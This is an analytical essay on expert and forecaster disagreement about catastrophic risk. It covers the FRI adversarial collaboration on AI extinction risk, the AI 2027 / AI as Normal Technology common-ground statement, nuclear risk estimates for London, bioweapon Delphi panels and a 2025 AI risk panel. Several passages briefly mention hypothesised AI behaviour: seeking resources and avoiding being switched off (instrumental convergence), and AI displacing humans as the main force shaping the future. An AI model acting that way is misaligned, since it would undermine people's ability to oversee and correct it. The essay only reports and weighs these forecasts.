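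The sceptics' summary of the case for concern was also recognisable. It covered the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the commercial and political pressure to be careless. One sceptic, called Blake in the report, wrote in an opponent's voice that, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the sceptics had not explained why instrumental convergence shouldn't be a worry. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

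These sceptics had heard the arguments and could repeat them, so this is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the tournament's result, which is that the superforecasters had never properly heard them.

But the test used summaries that pooled the answers of 11 people, so the whole group could look well informed about a point that only two members understood. The organisers also judged the match themselves. A stricter test would require members of each group to tell genuine arguments from opponents' imitations.

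The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments also left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive and several of them were unlikely. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The argument can greatly change an estimate. If five independent conditions each have a 50% chance, all five are met about 3% of the time. The probability of extinction is therefore about 3% if extinction requires all five, but about 97% if survival does. A sceptic who could list the dangers of AI but didn't know that opponents started from the second calculation would have missed much of the reason for their high estimates.

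People can also repeat an argument without knowing how its supporters would answer an objection. The report reproduces a long forum exchange between Blake and a moderator that goes further than the survey. The moderator argued that almost any purpose an AI might have would be easier to achieve with more resources, and that people could die as a side effect. Blake replied that an AI might need only a quiet place and a few solar panels to do mathematics forever. Blake accepted that the dangerous outcomes were possible, but thought worried people found them easier to imagine than the many harmless ones. Blake cited past alarms about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug as precedents.

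Blake clearly understood the argument and had thoughtful replies to it. The two disagreed about how likely its conclusion was, and Blake noted that they had no observations or mathematics to settle that. But one exchange can't show how well the other sceptics understood the case, and Blake's opponent was on the organisers' team.

The organisers asked participants what they thought of the other group, but didn't ask directly whether their opponents understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the sceptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

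Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the engagement hypothesis "moderate" in the summary of their report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. A follow-up could test for it by asking participants to predict how an opponent would respond to a new objection or piece of evidence.

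### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups seemed much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers surveyed everyone about six bad outcomes. Three were human extinction caused deliberately by AI, accidentally by AI, or by people misusing AI. The fourth was a halving of the population. The last two were a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, one caused by people misusing AI and the other by an AI accident or by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people didn't intend.

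| When at least one of the six outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30% chance of a very bad outcome according to the sceptics and 40% according to the concerned group, while adding the first three rows gives almost 40% for both. These totals are rough because medians for separate periods don't have to add up.

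*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That fairly describes the sceptics' forecasts, but the two groups were worried about different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% for deliberate extinction by AI and 3% for accidental extinction, while the sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. For a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% compared with 2%. The sceptics therefore placed most of their probability of catastrophe before 2100 on outcomes that humanity would survive.

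The survey widened the range of outcomes and lengthened the time period at once, but the effects of the two changes can be partly separated. At the end of the project, the groups' median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 5.3 apart in log-odds. The gap was 1.9 for any of the six outcomes before 2100, and 0.4 when the period was extended to 1,000 years. Measured this way, including milder outcomes accounted for about 70% of the apparent agreement. In percentage points, however, including them increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced it, to 10.

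Some disagreement also remained over the full 1,000 years. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes than the median sceptic did. The figures came from a single survey, so they don't show that discussion brought the groups together, and the two groups might have given similar answers before they met.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics, three of whom answered "never", gave 2450.

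The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last few difficulties have taken years. Machines might become good at cognitive tasks long before the physical tasks they would need to do to take control of resources. People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics' median probability of this last outcome by 2100 was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

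Both groups thought that AI would become very capable this century and that its long-term effects could be terrible. They disagreed about whether AI was likely to destroy humanity within the lifetime of people born today, and the longer survey didn't narrow that disagreement.

The difference in estimates may matter less for policy than its size would lead readers to expect. Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. Blake argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

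### Who took part

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, which helped in studying the causes of the disagreement but makes the result hard to generalise. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament, where they heard at least some of the case for concern and kept their estimates below 1%, so they were probably among the hardest superforecasters to persuade. A study that included people with weaker views might have found more convergence.

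Choosing people for their extreme views can also produce false convergence. Someone who gives an unusually low number will often give a more ordinary one when asked again, even if they have learned nothing. This probably had little effect here, because the organisers selected the sceptics on their 2022 forecasts and then asked everyone for a fresh estimate when the project began, by which time most of the drift would have happened.

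With 11 people in each group, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so a few revisions can shift it. One concerned participant moved from 25% to 20% because of the political reaction to AI, and the group's median moved by the same amount. The study had no control group to show the effect of the news alone, so it can't rule out that discussion had a small effect masked by events. The results make a large effect unlikely, unless the news pushed the groups apart at the same time.

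Open Philanthropy funded the study and had an unusually large role for a funder. Its staff recommended or approved concerned participants, suggested reading for the sceptics and supplied an expert for the question sessions. If a catastrophe happened, its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused it. The organisers reasonably wanted people who could argue well for concern, since critics had said the tournament lacked them. But the concerned group's 20% came from people whom a network worried about AI considered good advocates, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given a very different figure.

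One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument can't bring intelligent people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. He added that the sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas AI safety researchers would have to give up the belief that their work might save the world. He assumes that skill on short-run questions carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe, which nobody has shown. The sceptics' arguments also mostly failed to persuade the concerned group, several of whom had good short-run records.

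The institute asked whether fewer participants, more time, research assistants or meeting in person would have worked better. All are worth trying, but the engagement hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can always ask for more engagement. The sceptics had already spent 80 hours, about two full working weeks, and their mean estimate went down.

### How other adversarial collaborations end

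Opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 participants in 18 projects, on subjects from loss aversion to consciousness, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. When they were asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% of the answers described a change, 24% described no change, and 41% were mixed. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

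Even these figures may be too favourable. Everyone who replied had finished a collaboration or was close to finishing one, so people whose projects had collapsed are missing. The survey also relied on self-reports and did not measure participants' beliefs before and after. None of the 29 said the results had favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough given the evidence.

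The percentages can't be compared directly with the AI study. At least 15 of its 22 participants changed their estimates, but many of those changes were tiny, moved away from the other side's view or had nothing to do with the discussion. The projects that Isch and colleagues covered also had the advantage that participants designed an experiment or analysis together and then saw the results. Participants in the AI study could agree on what to look for, but most of their questions wouldn't have answers until 2030.

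Evidence doesn't always resolve a disagreement, because opponents may be able to agree only on tests of minor points. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in consciousness research, where supporters of rival theories needed experiments on which every theory made a prediction. Some of the resulting tests concerned side issues, and some theories needed extra assumptions to make any prediction. The AI study had a similar difficulty, since the best question its participants found for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

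Even so, 27 of the 29 scholars said they would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Most also thought the work was better than their other research. Several had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, a useful result that asking whether they changed their minds can miss.

### A joint statement about the next few years

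In November 2025, two groups of writers with opposing views of AI listed their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier argued against using extinction probabilities in policy, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

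The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three people involved in the statement attended and looked for strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise, they couldn't find any. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, later brought the five authors together and wrote a first draft, which they edited until it represented all their views.

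The version Asterisk published has 11 points, several of which are predictions. The authors agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that it might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They all thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.

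The authors also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous. On policy, they supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

Some of the agreement is conditional. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept the second statement because they didn't expect strong AGI that soon, and they would consider their view to have failed if it arrived. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought AI companies would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade.

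The statement gives no probability of catastrophe from either side, so it can't show convergence on one. The only forecasts it reports as having changed are the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI. These were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario in April 2025, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November. The dates had moved towards Kapoor and Narayanan's position, but the authors attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The concerned participants who reacted to the politics of 2023 had likewise moved towards their opponents for reasons that didn't come from them.

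## Nuclear and biological risk: exchanges between specialists and forecasters

In the best-documented exchange on nuclear risk, a forecasting group and a nuclear specialist published estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of about 15. The exchange took place in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The gap was wider than the factor of eight between AI experts and superforecasters in that year's tournament, even though researchers have studied nuclear war for eighty years and can draw on a long list of crises and false alarms.

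### A month in London

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in competitions, asked how likely someone staying in London was to die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Eight forecasters, five of them from the group, answered between 6 and 10 March. After dropping the highest and lowest answers, the group took the geometric mean of the rest, 24 in a million, and didn't recommend leaving major cities. The two dropped answers were about 110 in a million and 1 in 10 billion. Including them would have cut the estimate to 3 in a million.

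Later that month J. Peter Scoblic published a critique. He was a senior fellow at the think tank New America and had worked on the US Senate's approval of New START, an arms control treaty with Russia. Josh Rosenberg, who was then working with Philip Tetlock's research team, edited the piece and presented it as an example of adversarial collaboration. Scoblic was reluctant to estimate the probability of nuclear war but did so to find out where he and the forecasters disagreed.

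| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident hasn't managed to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of dying within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 |

The two sides gave fairly close estimates of whether a nuclear war would start. Scoblic reached his figure differently, by estimating a 5% chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Most of the gap between the two sides came from their views of what would happen after a nuclear war started.

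The step with the widest disagreement depends on whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had begun, which strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. Samotsvety expected chances to de-escalate at each stage, and thought an attack on London would provoke heavier retaliation than one elsewhere in Europe. Scoblic replied that 18% was a confident estimate for a question that remains unsettled. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and each side has a reason to fire first if it fears its weapons will be destroyed before launch.

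### What each side conceded

Two members of Samotsvety replied that two corrections would close the gap. They said that their readers would leave London early. They also said that Scoblic had relied on an earlier estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war, which was too high because its author had used the arithmetic mean of several forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds would have given 0.13% instead of 0.38%.

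Scoblic had taken the question to mean leaving London after nuclear war had begun but before a strike on the city, and he agreed that people who left sooner would have a much better chance. This first correction, using Samotsvety's figure for that step, would lower his estimate substantially, to about 130 in a million. Samotsvety said this fell within the range of its own forecasts, although it is slightly above the highest of them.

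The second correction has less effect than Samotsvety claimed. Scoblic said it would lower his estimate of nuclear war "a bit", but he had calculated his final figure from the chance of a conventional war, without using the yearly estimate. The two sides were only a factor of 1.5 apart on that step. If they had agreed on the start of the war and the evacuation, the step about London would still have left their estimates a factor of 3.6 apart.

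Samotsvety and Scoblic did argue about that step. Samotsvety listed four possible outcomes, including an isolated accident and containment within Europe, and reasoned that a forecaster with no information would give each one 25%. Scoblic pointed out that someone could divide "containment" into many smaller outcomes to make an attack on London look as unlikely as they wished. Neither persuaded the other. Scoblic never published a revised total, and Samotsvety promised to update its forecast but left the March figure at 24 in a million.

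Samotsvety made a new forecast in October, when the war had changed. It put the chance that London would be hit if nuclear conflict spread to NATO at 14% within a month and 23% within a year, so its estimate hadn't moved much towards Scoblic's 65%. The seven individual answers for the one-month period ran from 0.2% to 99.85%, so some of the forecasters disagreed with each other more than the group did with Scoblic.

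The group also misremembered Scoblic's forecast in its October post, six months after their careful written exchange. The post listed him as having given a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, but his 5% was for a conventional war within a year. The mistake raised his implied chance of a strike on London from about 0.07% a month to 3.2%, nearly fifty times too high.

An argument in the comments under the March forecast had more effect. One commenter guessed that the group's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because this was clearly not an average month. Misha Yagudin, one of the forecasters, replied that the average already includes the dangerous months. If at least one month in ten is as dangerous as this one, its risk can't be more than ten times the average, even if the other months carry no risk. The commenter called this a good argument and gave up the factor of 100, but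 still thought a factor of 10 was reasonable. Yagudin had changed the commenter's estimate by showing that two of the commenter's beliefs were inconsistent, without settling anything about Russia.

### Whether to use a number at all

In *An existential discussion*, a pair of articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) disagreed about something more basic. Martin Hellman, who helped invent public key cryptography, has studied nuclear risk since the 1980s. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet and had been Hellman's friend for fifty years, said he was not an expert on nuclear conflict.

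Hellman estimated the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war by ruling out figures that were too high or too low. He thought 10% was too high, because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 550 chance of surviving the roughly 60 years of deterrence it had already survived. He thought 0.1% was too low, because it would mean current policies could last for about a thousand years, through perhaps ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. That left about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. At 1% a year, a child born today would have a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war over a lifetime.

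Hellman's upper limit is easier to defend than his lower one. Sixty years without a nuclear war would have about a 94% chance if the yearly risk were 0.1% and a 55% chance if it were 1%, so the record is less than twice as likely at the lower risk. To rule out 0.1%, he had to rely on his judgement of how dangerous the crises were.

Cerf gave no probability before or after the discussion, so there was no gap between estimates for the exchange to narrow. He argued that mathematical arguments confuse many people, that others can twist estimates to support whatever they want, and that any risk of global nuclear war is unacceptable. The two also agreed from the start that governments couldn't rely on deterrence in the long run and should reduce the risk.

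Hellman and Cerf disagreed about persuasion. Hellman believed governments would do little until someone showed that the risk was unacceptably high, while Cerf expected people to dispute any figure that a study produced. Some specialists share Cerf's reluctance for a different reason. James Acton had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and strongly supports probabilistic forecasting, but Scoblic quoted him as saying that he couldn't estimate even the order of magnitude of the probability of nuclear use.

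### Comparing groups without an exchange

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

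Participants filled in two surveys, the first about what might cause a catastrophe and the second about policies to prevent one. They predicted the median expert's forecasts as part of the scoring, but the design had no stage in which they read each other's reasons and revised their estimates. The study compares specialists with forecasters and doesn't test whether exchange would make their forecasts converge.

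It does show that the groups can agree about policies while disagreeing about the size of the risk. The median expert thought a package of six measures, including a secure crisis communications network, would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a 42% reduction. Applying these reductions to the median risk estimates would leave the experts at 2.5% and the superforecasters at about 0.6%, with the ratio between the groups almost unchanged.

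The evidence that the groups agree is less detailed for biological risk. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could make a human-caused epidemic more likely, and how well safeguards would work. Rosenberg, now the institute's chief executive, later cited the study and its update as examples of superforecasters and domain experts being relatively aligned on AI's biological and cyber risks.

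That agreement doesn't show that exchange brought the groups together. The 2022 tournament can't resolve the question, because its teams didn't discuss the main questions about engineered pandemics. The groups could also share a mistake. Rosenberg has said that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate how quickly AI improves on benchmark tests, which could lead both groups to underestimate the risk of AI-enabled epidemics.

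### A day of argument about escalation

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops in which participants heard each other's reasons. The workshops covered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, and a few attended more than once. Every workshop used four invented crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths.

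Participants estimated the chance that a conflict would escalate from each level to the next. The levels ran from the first deaths, through a nuclear alert and nuclear use in the region, to a nuclear attack on a US state. For the first crisis, they wrote down their estimates for a step and then discussed how it might happen, without revealing their numbers. They could change any estimate until they handed in their answers. Keeping the numbers private let participants share knowledge without copying one another, but it also kept them from responding to each other's estimates as Aumann's theorem describes.

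The estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude. In one of the China crises, the estimates for an attack on a US state were 20 orders of magnitude apart. The organisers accepted that the difference between two extremely small estimates is probably not meaningful, since both mean that the person has dismissed the possibility. But the disagreement remained very large even among the estimates between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

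Expertise was unrelated to the estimates, unlike in the tournament and the 2024 survey, where specialists were more worried. The organisers analysed the final answers, which show how far apart people were after the discussion but not whether it had brought them closer. With only 12 to 14 people at each workshop and such a large spread of estimates, a modest difference between specialists and forecasters would also have been hard to detect.

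### Why the gaps might be smaller

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were closer on nuclear extinction than on AI extinction in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was hardly smaller. On nuclear catastrophe, the experts' estimate of 8% was only twice the superforecasters' 4%. The 2024 survey found a fivefold difference and the London exchange a fifteenfold one, so it isn't clear that gaps are generally smaller on nuclear risk than on AI.

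In the tournament, shorter horizons did not bring nuclear experts and superforecasters closer in relative terms. The experts' median for nuclear catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters' whether the deadline was 2030, 2050 or 2100. For nuclear extinction, the ratio was larger over shorter periods, at 20 for 2030, 12 for 2050 and 7 for 2100. These ratios are rough because there were only 13 nuclear experts. The gap in percentage points, however, was smaller for earlier dates because both groups' probabilities were lower. Samotsvety and Scoblic forecast a single month, and the ratio between their forecasts was the largest of all.

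People can disagree because nobody has stated how long the forecast period is. The Carnegie Endowment's organisers defined the period as however long the crisis lasted. Nuclear specialists mostly expected the crisis to be short, and some said a one-year limit would hardly change their estimates. Forecasters expected events to unfold more slowly and said a one-year limit would lower their estimates.

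There is better support for the explanation that forecasters' estimates are closer when they agree on how a catastrophe would happen. The tournament's two groups were closer on whether nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity than on whether they would kill almost everyone. The second outcome depends much more on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. The institute suggested that this dispute might explain why the groups were further apart on extinction.

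Specialists don't fully agree on how a nuclear war would start. Scoblic was 95% confident that conventional fighting would come before a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, thought the most likely route was an accident or a response to a false alarm. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, each participant was on average 70% to 75% confident in a single route to all-out war, but the group chose five to eight different routes for each crisis. For one of the North Korea crises, one participant was almost certain that an attack on a US state would come directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that the conflict would pass through every level of escalation first.

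Nuclear forecasters share a record of narrowly avoided wars, while AI forecasters have nothing comparable for extinction. In the tournament, people with higher nuclear forecasts tended to give these incidents more weight. The commenter who argued with Yagudin thought the list made it hard to believe that the chance of nuclear war over the past 70 years had been below 50%. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the world had come close so often without a war, the typical near miss couldn't have been very dangerous.

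Forecasters also disagree about how to use the historical record. In a book chapter, Hellman compared each year of deterrence to a coin toss and hoped to learn more by studying incidents short of war. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that the years are not independent, since war was less likely in 1963 because leaders had come so close to it in 1962. If that is right, a near miss may reduce the risk for a while, and counting near misses would overstate the danger. AI-enabled epidemics are also hard to fit with this explanation, because they have no historical record, yet Rosenberg describes the two groups as relatively aligned on them.

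Dividing an estimate into steps helped Samotsvety and Scoblic discover that they had read the evacuation question differently, which accounted for a factor of nearly three in the difference between their estimates. They might never have noticed if each had published only a total. But small disagreements about several steps multiply into a large one. As the Carnegie Endowment's organisers noted, someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion.

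Breaking a forecast into steps may also leave out some routes to the outcome. In October 2022, Samotsvety estimated a 0.02% chance that London would be hit within one to three months, using a chain of steps that ran through Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. The same forecasters also estimated the chance directly for October alone, and their combined estimate was 0.066%. Some of the difference may come from omitted routes, such as a false alarm unconnected to Ukraine. At least one forecaster thought that accidental launches accounted for most of the risk.

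Some of the steps are easier to check than others. Scoblic could base his estimate of a conventional war on a long history of confrontations between NATO and Russia, including a 2018 battle in Syria where American troops fought Russian mercenaries without the conflict spreading. He had no such history for the chance that a nuclear war in Europe would reach London, the step where he and the forecasters disagreed most.

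## Delphi panels and expert workshops

The first Delphi panel was also about nuclear war, and its members converged much more than Samotsvety and Scoblic did. In the early 1950s, researchers at RAND asked seven experts to choose industrial targets in the United States as a Soviet planner would, and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the fifth questionnaire, the range was 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.

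The panel in Dalkey and Helmer's experiment, published in 1963, consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer passed on data that one panel member had asked for and factors that another thought relevant, but tried to conceal the experts' estimates from each other. Many later panels showed everyone the group's median. The RAND experts had less opportunity to copy each other, so more of the narrowing of their estimates probably came from the information they received.

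The experts' question was also easier to agree on than most questions about catastrophe, because they assumed a Soviet attack and estimated its effects rather than its probability. Those effects depended partly on how much damage a factory could take and how soon it could reopen. Since the attack never happened, nobody knows whether the final range was more accurate than the first answers.

### Biological weapons

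A later panel did estimate the likelihood of an attack. The US government had suspended funding for some influenza experiments until it could weigh their risks and benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that this first required judging how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security. They recruited 59 current and former officials, academics and people from industry, who answered anonymously, read each other's answers and could then revise their own.

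*Risk* (2015), a blog post reproducing an Ars Technica article about the study, reports estimates of the probability of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years. They ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%. The post gives only one set of estimates and doesn't say which round it came from, so it shows how far apart informed people were but not how much the feedback changed their estimates.

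Someone who answers 100% can't be persuaded by the others' reasons, unless they had only rounded up, but someone who answers 1% still can. That might happen here because there had been so few attacks that the participants had little history to weigh against those reasons.

The threshold was low for a study of national security. An attack like the one in Oregon in 1984, when members of a religious commune made about 750 people ill by putting salmonella in salad bars, would have met it. Some participants may have had a similar incident in mind while others imagined an epidemic, and they couldn't have seen this difference from feedback that showed only numbers.

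People with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the other participants, and baby boomers gave higher estimates than younger participants. The generational difference may reflect experiences such as living through the Cold War weapons programmes, or the jobs that older participants held. A summary of the group's answers doesn't explain why participants started from different positions.

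The ten years ended in 2025, apparently without an attack of this kind. One outcome can't settle who was the better forecaster, but it shows the risk of assuming that the middle of a panel's estimates is safe. If feedback had drawn everyone to 57.5%, the panel would have agreed perfectly and each member would have had a squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.0001 for someone who stayed at 1%.

### The AI panel of 2025

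*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to systems that pursue their own goals. They rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. In October and November, they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

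The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. With cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10%. The table covers the five risks the panel considered most severe without new precautions. The last column gives an estimate of how widely individual answers varied, calculated from the confidence interval and the number of experts.

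| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 20 points |
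| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 20 points |

For all five risks, the implied standard deviation is larger than the mean. Nobody could answer below zero, so the answers must have been lopsided, probably with many low estimates and a few very high ones. For example, if four-fifths of the experts had put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 8% and the rest at 75%, the mean and spread would have been about the same as in the table. The calculation of the standard deviations assumes that everyone with the relevant expertise answered. If a fifth of them didn't, the standard deviations would be about a tenth smaller.

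Saeri and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, than about some more familiar ones. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method reveals these disagreements but doesn't resolve them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, though the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gives little reason to expect that.

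The paper reports the panel's final answers but doesn't compare the rounds, so it doesn't show how far the feedback moved anyone. The data are public, so this could be checked. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which probably discouraged changes because leaving an answer alone took less effort than reconsidering it.

The experts' comments show that they read each other's reasons and sometimes rejected them. Several had blamed biased AI on the developers' choice of training data. One expert called this "a mere hand-waving argument" and said users should bear more responsibility, just as people blame the attacker for a stabbing and not the knife's manufacturer.

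Another comment identified a disagreement about whether the experts should count all the harm that AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. On the second count, the harm depends on the alternative to the formula, which might be an expensive test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about the formula and still rate its harm differently.

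#### What counted as consensus

The panel also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted an item as reaching consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% according to the supplement) matched the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of 3, "moderately vulnerable".

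Part of that contrast comes from the definition. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so the panel is already most of the way to meeting the second condition. With a median of 3, a panel that splits 30%, 40% and 30% between 2, 3 and 4 fails the test, even though nobody is more than one point from the median.

The organisers set no such threshold for the chance of catastrophe, because the experts had given whole distributions. The organisers also asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, and the answers were scattered. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 27% of the lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%.

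#### A million deaths or $100 billion

The panel's figures look far higher than those from the 2022 tournament, but a catastrophe in the tournament had to kill about 800 million people. The Delphi panel's highest level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would have qualified on financial losses alone.

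Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range, but nobody can tell how much of the difference would remain if both groups answered the same question. The panel also reported means instead of the medians used for the tournament figures. In the invented example with answers of 8% and 75%, the median is 8%, so using it instead of the mean lowers the headline figure by a factor of almost three.

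The broad definition can also make experts appear to agree when they don't. An expert thinking of $100 billion in cybercrime losses and one thinking of the end of privacy could both answer 20%. The paper acknowledges that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level, and that the thresholds may not be equally grave. A permanent authoritarian takeover, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which stopped at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which started at $100 billion.

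Readers also can't add up the 18 risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the panel didn't estimate. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance would be 85%. But an AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, and with that kind of overlap, the chance might be little higher than the largest single figure.

### Workshops that preserve disagreement

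Engineers who study rare hazards to nuclear sites have tried a different approach, bringing experts together without expecting them to agree. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States gave very different average results for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee found that much of the difference came from how the studies had used their experts. Its 1997 guidance, since revised by American regulators, was that a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the informed technical community's interpretations.

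The guidance separates two roles that forecasters usually combine. A proponent argues for one model of how earthquakes behave, while an evaluator judges every credible model, including those they reject, and gives each a weight. In the most demanding studies, experts must act as evaluators rather than proponents. A facilitator questions their reasoning and makes sure they have considered the alternatives.

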